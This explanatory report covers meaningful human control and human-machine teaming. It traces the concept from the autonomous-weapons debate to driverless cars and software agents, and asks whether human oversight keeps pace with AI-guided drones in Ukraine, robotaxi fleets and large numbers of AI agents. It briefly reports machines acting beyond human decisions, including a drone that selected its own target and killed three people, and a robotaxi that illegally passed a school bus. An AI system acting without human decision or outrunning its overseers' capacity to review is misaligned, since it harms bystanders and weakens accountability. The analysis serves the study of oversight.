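# Human-machine teaming and meaningful human control when autonomous systems are deployed in large numbers

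## What do human-machine teaming and meaningful human control mean?

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task over time, and their roles can shift. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people determine a system's morally important decisions, with enough time, information and authority to do so, and can answer for those decisions. This idea began in a campaign against autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to driverless cars, surgical robots and software that screens job applicants. Teaming is one way designers hope to meet the requirement.

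*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario that shows what the basic terms refer to. There has been an explosion in a block of flats in a fictitious country where a separatist and terrorist group is active, and nobody knows yet whether it was an accident or an attack. Three soldiers on foot and five dog-shaped robots go in to find the victims. The robots carry cameras, heat sensors, microphones and loudspeakers, but no weapons. They can navigate and recognise objects in their camera images without constant supervision, but they cannot cope with surprises as a person can. Suppose that one of the soldiers is in charge of all five robots.

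Each robot is an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses some of its actions without a person approving each one. Most of these choices, such as where to put a foot on the stairs, are trivial. Others are moral decisions, which affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. A robot that enters a home to look for a bomber reduces the residents' privacy to protect the neighbourhood. A robot that goes to one casualty first leaves another waiting. Holding back or passing the choice to someone else can also be a moral decision.

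The five robots are of one type, meaning they share a design and software version. The damaged flats are one context, or kind of setting, and a roadside checkpoint would be another. If the robots divided the floors among themselves and the soldier gave orders only to the group, they would form a swarm. Fan-out is the largest number of robots the soldier could operate at once without their performance falling below a set level. Long before the search, designers may have repeatedly had operators and affected people examine how the robots decide, and changed the design in response. This is called refinement with stakeholders, and van Diggelen's team at the Dutch research organisation TNO began it with soldiers for this scenario.

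### Teaming, remote piloting and monitoring

In remote piloting, a person steers and the machine does nothing without an instruction. The armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 worked this way. They drew plenty of ethical criticism, but as van Diggelen and colleagues point out, they did not start the debate on meaningful human control, because a person made each decision to release a weapon. Armed forces want machines with more autonomy because radio links fail indoors or under jamming, and because some events, such as the approach of a hypersonic missile, move too fast for a remote pilot. There may also be too many machines for the available pilots, so large numbers are part of the reason for building autonomous systems as well as a difficulty in controlling them.

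Passive monitoring is the other extreme, in which the machine does the work and a person watches, ready to step in if something goes wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues object that this gives the person the dull and time-consuming job of a failsafe. In a team, the machine does part of the coordinating. A robot might search a corridor alone, signal that it has found a family behind a door, wait while the soldier decides what to do, and then carry on. The TNO researchers describe such arrangements as "team design patterns", reusable schemes for who does which task and when it changes hands. In one pattern, the person watches for moral problems and takes over when one appears. In another, the machine detects a morally sensitive situation and calls the person, who makes the decision. The second pattern plausibly requires much less of the person's attention, but it fails whenever the machine misses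 the warning signs.

Writers define human-machine teaming differently. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), distinguishes teaming from interaction through an interface and describes it as a partnership towards a shared objective. It rates teaming high on human involvement and low to medium on machine autonomy, and reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for partnerships with highly autonomous agents. Other writers use "human-machine teaming" for both. The survey also stresses the shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of who does what. Team members need time to build one, and van Diggelen and colleagues likewise expect people to control a machine better as they learn to predict it.

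### From a campaign demand to a philosophical account

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. The group released the paper as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). A British minister had just promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said that this could be legal.

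Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for human control over individual attacks. Under its proposal, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The group allowed that one attack may include several targets, but said control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

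*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had since begun to use the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so it could mean control over a weapon system, over certain functions of the weapon, or over each attack. These demands differ greatly when there are many machines, because a person can approve a weapon system once but must exercise control over attacks each time one occurs. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) records that by 2014 the concept was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and that it still has no universally accepted definition.

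For delegates to those talks, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the requirement to two premises. Most people find it unacceptable that a machine should apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From these they drew four elements:

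- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes accepted that where machines act too fast for people, another system or process might have to make the timely intervention. But they held that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and that a general order from high in the chain of command is not enough. They acknowledge a weakness in this rule, which is that the law does not specify how far apart the targets of one "attack" may be or how long it may last. With autonomous weapons, a single "attack" could come to cover so much that a commander could predict very little of what would follow from an order.

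None of this explained why some kinds of control make a person responsible and others do not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took up that question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from a theory of responsibility for ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees every reason to go out and help an injured neighbour, but cannot, does not meet the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so they apply both conditions to it.

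The first becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual and modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would register children at a target if, and only if, they were there, and its behaviour would change if the commander's reasons changed. Good results so far do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and not with the humidity.

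This differs from the usual engineering idea of control, which is a causal link between an operator and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns how well a system's behaviour fits the controller's reasons and goals. The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. For example, a driverless car may have to follow a public authority's traffic rules, whatever the passenger would prefer. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over the weapon.

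The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one then satisfies the condition, which results in a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody had enough control or foresight. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes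 the whole purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding such gaps.

Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that sound planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can exercise control from a distance and ahead of time, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it, because a commander would have to understand the weapon's software, its reliability in the place where it is used and the training of its operators, among much else.

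Engineers have found the theory hard to apply. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) complains that the theory gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems and that competing interpretations of it have diverged. One attempt to make it concrete is the moral operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, behaves in a morally acceptable way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took the car industry's operational design domain, which covers conditions such as road layout and weather, and added social values and norms.

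### Who makes the decision?

The TNO definition of 2023 is simpler and in one respect stricter. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that under meaningful human control, people have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make all moral decisions, and machines make none. Machines may still carry out moral decisions that people made earlier. For example, a guided torpedo makes no decision when it hits, because the crew chose the target before launch.

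There is, however, a spectrum between carrying out a decision and making one. The TNO chapter's next examples after the torpedo are a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. Somewhere along this series the machine begins to interpret its orders, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the line cannot be clearly defined and depends on expert judgement. They also discuss machines that reason morally with values learned from people. Many would call such machines incompatible with meaningful human control, but van Diggelen and colleagues allow that the machines' decisions might count as indirectly human-controlled, and that this might be the only feasible kind of control for highly capable machines in complex settings.

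The difference between the TNO definition and the Delft account matters when many systems are deployed. Under the TNO definition, a human must make every moral decision, either at the time or beforehand. The Delft account allows a system to decide a case that nobody considered, provided that the system responds to the right reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it.

### Control before the event, and control during it

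Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish between prior and real-time control. People exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, through plans, limits and instructions. For example, the soldier might order before the search that no robot may enter an occupied home. People exercise real-time control while the problem is occurring, by approving or correcting what a robot does or by taking over. If a robot's camera shows an injured woman through an open door, the soldier might send it in.

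Prior control gives people time to think and consult others, but the further ahead they decide, the less they know about the situation. Whoever wrote the rule about occupied homes may not have anticipated a case like the injured woman's. Real-time control can use everything the robot's sensors and the link convey, but people may have only seconds to act, and they lose this control if the link fails. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

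Returning control to a person too late can do more harm than good. If an automated car on a motorway suddenly hands control back to its driver in a difficult situation, the driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act well, yet is likely to take the blame. The TNO chapter calls this a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a badly designed system.

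Related terms describe the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action, like the soldier who confirms every entry into a room. A person on the loop can watch and override, like the soldier who follows five video feeds and can call a robot back. A person out of the loop does neither, as when a robot loses its connection to the soldier in the basement.

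These positions are not degrees of control, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone in the loop may approve by reflex. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual obstacles for an operator in a military "kill chain", which are incomplete information, very little time, and a tendency to accept passively what the machine proposes. That tendency is automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a person on the loop may achieve no more if the systems act at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Someone out of the loop may have exercised a good deal of control beforehand, as the torpedo's crew did.

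### The worry about large numbers

All these forms of control take up people's time and attention. A team of five robots and three soldiers may be manageable, but with thousands or millions of autonomous systems, there may not be enough people to control them. The shortage could arise at three points, which roughly match the layers that Roff and Moyes set out for control before, during and after the use of force in war.

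People have to shape how a system makes decisions before it is used. Operators and affected people need to examine its behaviour, disagree about it and see the design change in response. If each new type of system and each new context for an existing type needs this process, there could be too few people able to take part. Extra copies of the same type may add little work, or they may add a lot if large numbers of copies behave differently together.

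People have to supervise autonomous systems during use, and the work this takes depends on how many copies are active at once and how often each one needs a decision. Past some number of copies, a supervisor would miss the moments that call for intervention or turn to them too late to understand what is happening.

After autonomous systems are used, people have to review the systems' decisions to find errors, correct the design and take responsibility for harm. This work grows with the number of decisions, and one software agent can make a great many in a day. Reviewers might see only a small fraction of them, or approve most of what they see out of habit.

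Weakness at one point may not undermine human control if the others are strong. Careful preparation might make up for limited supervision, and later review might catch what both missed. The strongest form of the worry is that preparation, supervision and review all fail together, and that systems keep making moral decisions that no person shaped, watched or checked.

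## Are autonomous systems spreading faster than the people who can oversee them?

The worry about large numbers rests on the assumption that autonomous systems are multiplying faster than the people who could prepare, supervise and review them. Checking this requires counting both the machines and the people in each domain. Governments and companies often publish the number of machines, but much less often the number of people. The clearest example of a published count of people comes from a single robotaxi company.

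### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone units struck more than a million verified targets between January and mid-July 2026, according to defence ministry figures that Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*. Successful strikes rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, or about one every 13 seconds. In the first half of the year, Ukraine's procurement agency awarded drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias ($7.5 billion), twice as much as in the same months of 2025. For comparison, the country's whole drone industry had revenues of just over 44 billion hryvnias in 2023, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025).

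In July the ministry said that drones carried out around 90% of strikes on Russian targets. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that by September Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July, was putting the figure at 95%. These claims come from a government at war and a politician who made drones his priority, so they are more reliable on the direction of change than on exact amounts.

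A pilot still steers most of these drones by camera until they hit something. The number of piloted drones can grow only as fast as the number of pilots, unless each pilot flies more often. Others use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software guides the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies now do this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Operators send a few drones to an area without designating a target, and the software picks one that matches a category it was trained on.

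A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, so an observer cannot tell them apart in flight. Investigators learned how the drone in the Hindustan Times' headline worked only because they recovered its computer from the wreckage and found the software unencrypted. This difficulty is one reason to distrust any count of drones that choose their own targets.

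In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold that year. (Brave1 is a state-backed cluster of defence technology firms.) The ministry gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from a few hundred strikes or many thousands. It also did not distinguish between AI guiding a drone in the last seconds and AI choosing the target.

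Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, writes that reliable numbers for AI-guided drones are unavailable, but that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used. There is even less evidence about drones that choose their own targets, and most of it concerns individual models. Russia's V2U carries an Nvidia computer that selects targets after launch, and versions from late 2025 had no communications hardware. Fedorov has said that Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that selected targets without contact with a pilot, but it is not yet in mass production.

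Ukraine's Hornet, a loitering munition (a drone that can search an area before diving on a target), may be the exception. A defence source told the military publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. In Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, a weapons expert says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where the AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. The defence ministry maintains that a human still decides on each strike. That is easier to accept when a pilot has picked out a vehicle than when someone may only have chosen a stretch of road for a Hornet to search.

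If the source is right, Hornets are still a small part of the war. At June's rate, Ukraine would have made about 600,000 successful drone strikes in three months, and 10,000 Hornet launches is less than 2% of that. The comparison is rough because it measures launches against hits.

### The people behind the drones

Figures for people are less complete, and most cover soldiers in general. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, collects several. When Fedorov took office, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Front-line units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30%. Drone operators are also targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week during a campaign by Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon.

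Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. People validate these targets and decide which are worth a munition. The Cipher Brief article asks when such validation becomes a fiction, with exhausted analysts approving whatever the software proposes. That depends on how many analysts share the work. One analyst on duty would have 50 seconds per target and could only rubber-stamp it, but if twenty were on duty, each would have nearly 17 minutes per target, which could be enough for a serious check.

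Oversight before use can also be limited. In the ministry's September test, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their six products for purchase after at most 21 attacks across all seven companies. The published criteria did not include whether a drone would avoid attacking a civilian lorry.

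The ministry called this the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria. Ukrainian units were already using more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, so comparable public testing had covered only a fraction of them. The companies may well have tested their products more thoroughly in private.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

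The reasons for autonomy given earlier (lost radio links, speed and a shortage of operators) all matter in Ukraine. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that jamming had cut the hit rate of manually controlled drones to 30–50% and hoped that AI guidance would raise it to 80%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law now sells a guidance module for as little as $150 and says that it multiplies hit rates by two to five. A drone without a radio link also does not reveal its operator's location.

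Militaries can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia was the first to widely use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and it has also used networks of drones that relay one another's signals. Both methods keep a person in contact with the machine.

The clearest case for autonomy on grounds of speed is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each interception. When many drones attack at once, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This argument is strongest for defence against other machines, because a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander and a delay is more likely to do so. It is much weaker for a planned attack on a supply route, where a commander may have hours to decide. An Octopus and a Hornet may both select targets, but they raise very different moral questions,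 so a useful count of such drones would count them separately.

The remaining reason is a shortage of operators. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that drones that recognise targets themselves ease the burden on front-line personnel. McAuliffe writes that full autonomy reduces the number of operators a massive drone fleet needs. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy.

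This third reason, a shortage of operators, matters most for human oversight. An army with plenty of operators might still want autonomy because of jamming or speed, and could assign the spare operators to supervise. An army short of operators buys autonomy so that each machine needs less of a person's time and each person can handle more machines. Training more supervisors would be the obvious remedy, but it requires the same people the army lacks. In this case the shortage contributes to the spread of autonomous systems, even though it looks like a reason to hold them back.

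The effect has limits, because an army that can protect the link between operators and robots can respond to a lack of soldiers without giving up human decisions. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and crews reloaded them every 48 hours, which saved infantry. Remote work could also draw on people who cannot serve at the front.

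### American and Chinese programmes

The United States is building autonomous aircraft in much smaller numbers and at far higher prices. Under the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, uncrewed jets will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both competing prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, into production. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at a target price of about $30 million each, or some $4.5 billion for the airframes. One jet at that price costs as much as about 75,000 of the cheapest Ukrainian attack drones, which cost around $400 each.

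The number of jets is small, but the person directing them may already be busy. In a recent trial, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical instructions while flying the F-22, and the YFQ-44A's software carried them out. The programme also adds to the work of testing, because the Pentagon buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft. A YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' software in mid-flight, so one aircraft can change from one type of system to another during a single flight.

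American forces are using cheap drones as well. The Cipher Brief article reports that both sides in the war with Iran are deploying thousands of semi-autonomous attack drones. China's state broadcaster claimed in January 2026 that one soldier had controlled a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones. Nobody has independently verified this. If it is accurate, it shows that one soldier can command that many drones as a group, but not how many of their individual decisions the soldier could have followed.

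### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Driverless taxis provide the best figures for comparing the number of machines with the number of people overseeing them. In February 2026, the American company Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. Half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

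Waymo says that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so it would be wrong to conclude that one person can supervise 43 cars. The agents answer requests from the cars, which can reject their advice. If a car does not detect that it needs help, nobody checks on it, as in any team where the machine has to request human help.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's number of agents is public, but outsiders can't judge whether 70 people are too few without knowing how many requests they receive. Markey's staff found no federal standards for this kind of work.

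Waymo's fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported in late October that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first goal would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so it deserves some scepticism. But even 20,000 cars would need only about 470 agents on duty at February's ratio. Covering one post around the clock takes roughly four full-time workers, so the total would be around 2,000 employees. A large company can hire that many people, so Waymo's staffing depends mainly on what it is willing to spend, whereas the Ukrainian army faces an absolute shortage.

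China began with far more people per car. Its regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website that tracks signs of progress. Under the old rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 operators on duty in February. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving*, Peng says the ratio of staff to vehicles will not rise significantly as the fleet expands. This is a modest promise, because at a constant ratio the number of staff would still grow as fast as the number of cars.

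Average ratios also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, emergency systems pulled Pony.ai's robotaxis over. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. If a similar storm stopped every car in a fleet with one agent for every 43 cars, and each car took two minutes to check, the last passengers would wait almost an hour and a half. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can fall short in a storm because systems of the same type in the same place tend to run into trouble at the same time.

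Reviewing crashes seems more manageable. Waymo vehicles were involved in 797 crashes in six months, counting any physical contact, according to federal records cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That is about 30 a week, few enough for a small team to investigate one by one. Such records omit decisions that caused no contact, such as passing too close to a cyclist. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

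A fleet with few human overseers can still have a good safety record. Waymo's own data show 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over 271 million miles, and Harkey's institute found 68% fewer crashes overall. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such totals can obscure unusual cases and minor incidents, where reviewers might find decisions that people would not endorse.

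### Software agents

A software agent, as the term is used here, is a program that uses a language model to plan a step, carry it out with the tools it has, observe the result and repeat. Companies can start new agents almost immediately, without a factory or a road permit. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 agents were running at one time on its most-used internal platform, more than seven times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet.

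Agents are also working for longer without stopping. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that the longest sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes before a stop within three months. Longer runs mean fewer interruptions, but not necessarily few enough for people to handle. If 30,000 agents each needed a person once every 45 minutes, they would generate 40,000 requests an hour. At one minute per request, about 670 people would have to work continuously to answer them. These numbers are illustrative, since 45 minutes describes only the longest sessions and Anthropic's internal agents may behave differently.

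The amount of work to check at each stop is growing as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, so a reviewer may receive two working days' worth of output at once. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic admits human code review has become its new bottleneck. The company relates this to Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay slow limit the whole. This is the most direct statement by any of these organisations that its machines produce more than its reviewers can check, but it is one company's account of itself, with no published measure of the backlog.

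Programming may even be one of the easier fields in which to oversee agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that other programs can check much of an agent's code and that errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. If agents spread through professions like law as they have through programming, review would depend on people who take years to train.

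### Where nobody measures oversight

Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Whether a fleet is near that point depends on how often its systems need a person, how long each case takes to judge properly, how many cases arrive together, and how many qualified people are available. A headcount measures only the last of these, and Waymo is the only organisation discussed here that has supplied one.

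The premise therefore holds to different degrees. In Ukraine, drone strikes nearly doubled in five months while the army was short of soldiers, but most of the drones still had pilots. A shortage of oversight is most plausible for AI-guided strikes and target lists, but the numbers of machines acting alone and of people checking them are not public. For robotaxis, the evidence does not show a shortage of suitable people. Companies have chosen to employ few of them per car, and they withhold the figures that would show whether that is enough. In software, Anthropic's code-review bottleneck supports the premise, but only at one firm.

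Agents on the open internet may be impossible to count. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single organisation can at least count its own agents and reviewers, but no one can count either in the open setting, where a harmful interaction may involve agents whose owners do not know of each other.

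## What does it take to refine one system's decisions with stakeholders and operators?

The counts so far cover people who supervise machines or check their work. Someone must first work out how a machine should make decisions, which can take a long time even for a single system. One research team spent a year on this for a program that matches donated food with charities.

A common method is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman first proposed and which emerged in human-computer interaction research in the early 1990s. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes how designers collect the values of users and communities, turn these into norms, and turn the norms into specific design requirements. For a search robot, the value might be privacy, the norm might be that the robot should not watch people in their homes without good reason, and the requirement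 might be that it deletes footage of any room where nobody needs help.

The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system (the soldiers who work with the robot), from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects (the residents of the flats). *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that indirect stakeholders could in theory include everyone on the planet. Researchers have therefore narrowed the group to people whom the technology significantly affects, but they still decide for themselves who those people are.

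### The steps, and how TNO followed them

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a cycle of analysis, design and evaluation that a team repeats. They don't prescribe fixed methods, because the choice depends on the budget, the time available and whether stakeholders are willing to take part.

Designers first need to know what the machine's sensors pick up, how it forms plans and whether it keeps learning. A machine that adapts to its surroundings is harder to predict, and so harder to control, than a pre-programmed one, which usually behaves the same way each time. TNO's robot was comparable to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities the team expected such a machine to have in about eight years.

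The designers then work with people who know the setting to find out who makes which moral decisions, with what information and under how much time pressure, and write scenarios from the answers. Some scenarios go to plan and others are "what-if" cases in which something goes wrong. In TNO's story of the explosion, a second team of soldiers and robots covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent another attack while the first searches for victims. The researchers added variations in which the robot works out of the soldier's sight, helps to decide which victims need treatment first, or loses its network connection.

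Next, the team goes through each scenario to find the points where values conflict, such as when a robot reaches the door of a private home. At each of these points, a person has to make the decision. The researchers identified three risks in advance: harm to civilians, invasion of privacy and danger to friendly troops. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend a mixed group for this step, such as soldiers, ethicists and people who can represent civilians.

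In the first design, the researchers deliberately gave the robots no capacity for moral reasoning and left the team design pattern undecided. A robot that resolved dilemmas by itself would have hidden the problems they wanted the soldiers to notice.

Eight soldiers then came to TNO's laboratory and walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. The trial tested how much control they felt they had and prepared them for a values workshop a week later. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people must be immersed in a situation before they can appreciate its moral conflicts, and the week in between gave the soldiers time to think about the experience.

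### What the soldiers said

After the trial, some of the soldiers said control mattered to them, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

At the workshop, the soldiers went through the scenario again and named the values at stake, which the researchers arranged in a map with three layers. The first layer, for the mission, contained justice, peace, safety, health and privacy; the second, for the robot, contained accuracy, reliability and transparency; and the third, for how people and robots work together, contained trust, training and accountability.

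The soldiers disagreed with one another, or were torn themselves, about some priorities. Speed conflicted with care, and one soldier would always have put care first. Another accepted risk to the troops for the sake of civilians, reasoning that an army that wanted to avoid risk could have stayed at home. The soldiers expected people to remain responsible for judging which victims to treat first. One reason to doubt the robot was that its camera, 70 cm above the floor, could miss a victim whom a standing person would see. The soldiers also expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and disappear quickly.

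The researchers turned the soldiers' remarks into requirements for the next design:

| What the soldiers said | Requirement for the next design |
|---|---|
| Approving many of the robot's actions would be too much work. | Limit the amount of communication between soldier and robot. |
| They lost track of a robot out of sight, and could not be sure that a robot in view was not hostile. | Help soldiers to know where the robot is and what it is doing. |
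| An unarmed robot cannot arrest anyone, and an enemy who spots it knows that troops are near. | Keep the robot in the same place as people. |
| Covert missions need silence, which such a robot may not manage even in eight years. | Do not use the robot on missions that require silence. |
| Missions seldom go to plan. | Enable the robot to work out when and how to carry out instructions prepared for likely changes. |

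Some of these requirements conflict. A soldier who wants to know what a distant robot is doing needs more messages from it, but the first requirement calls for less communication. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest addressing this with more control in advance. The last requirement is harder to reconcile with their definition, under which machines make no moral decisions. If a robot chooses when to leave one casualty and look for the next, that choice could be a moral decision.

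Others besides soldiers have objected to constant approval. In *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019) list the drawbacks of adding human control to an automated process. Someone has to build a way to monitor the process, and the process may have to pause while a person decides. They argue that when each decision is trivial, the lost efficiency can outweigh the benefit. This is hard to apply to a search robot because many of its decisions are trivial but a few are not, and neither the soldier nor the robot can always tell in advance which are which.

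After this the cycle starts again with a revised design. Calvert describes a similar process for automated cars, which continues after the cars are on the road. Designers, regulators and society can bring about deliberate updates, while drivers improve their control through training and experience.

### Measuring control

Designers need a way to measure control to judge whether a new design is better than the last. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures. *Experienced control* is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can assess through questionnaires and interviews. *Moral ability* is whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and understand the moral consequences. This depends on what the operator's equipment shows in real-time control, and on how accurately planners can predict the situation in prior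 control. *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behaviour agrees with the person's moral values. Researchers cannot observe those values directly, so one option is to ask afterwards whether the team's decisions seemed ethically appropriate.

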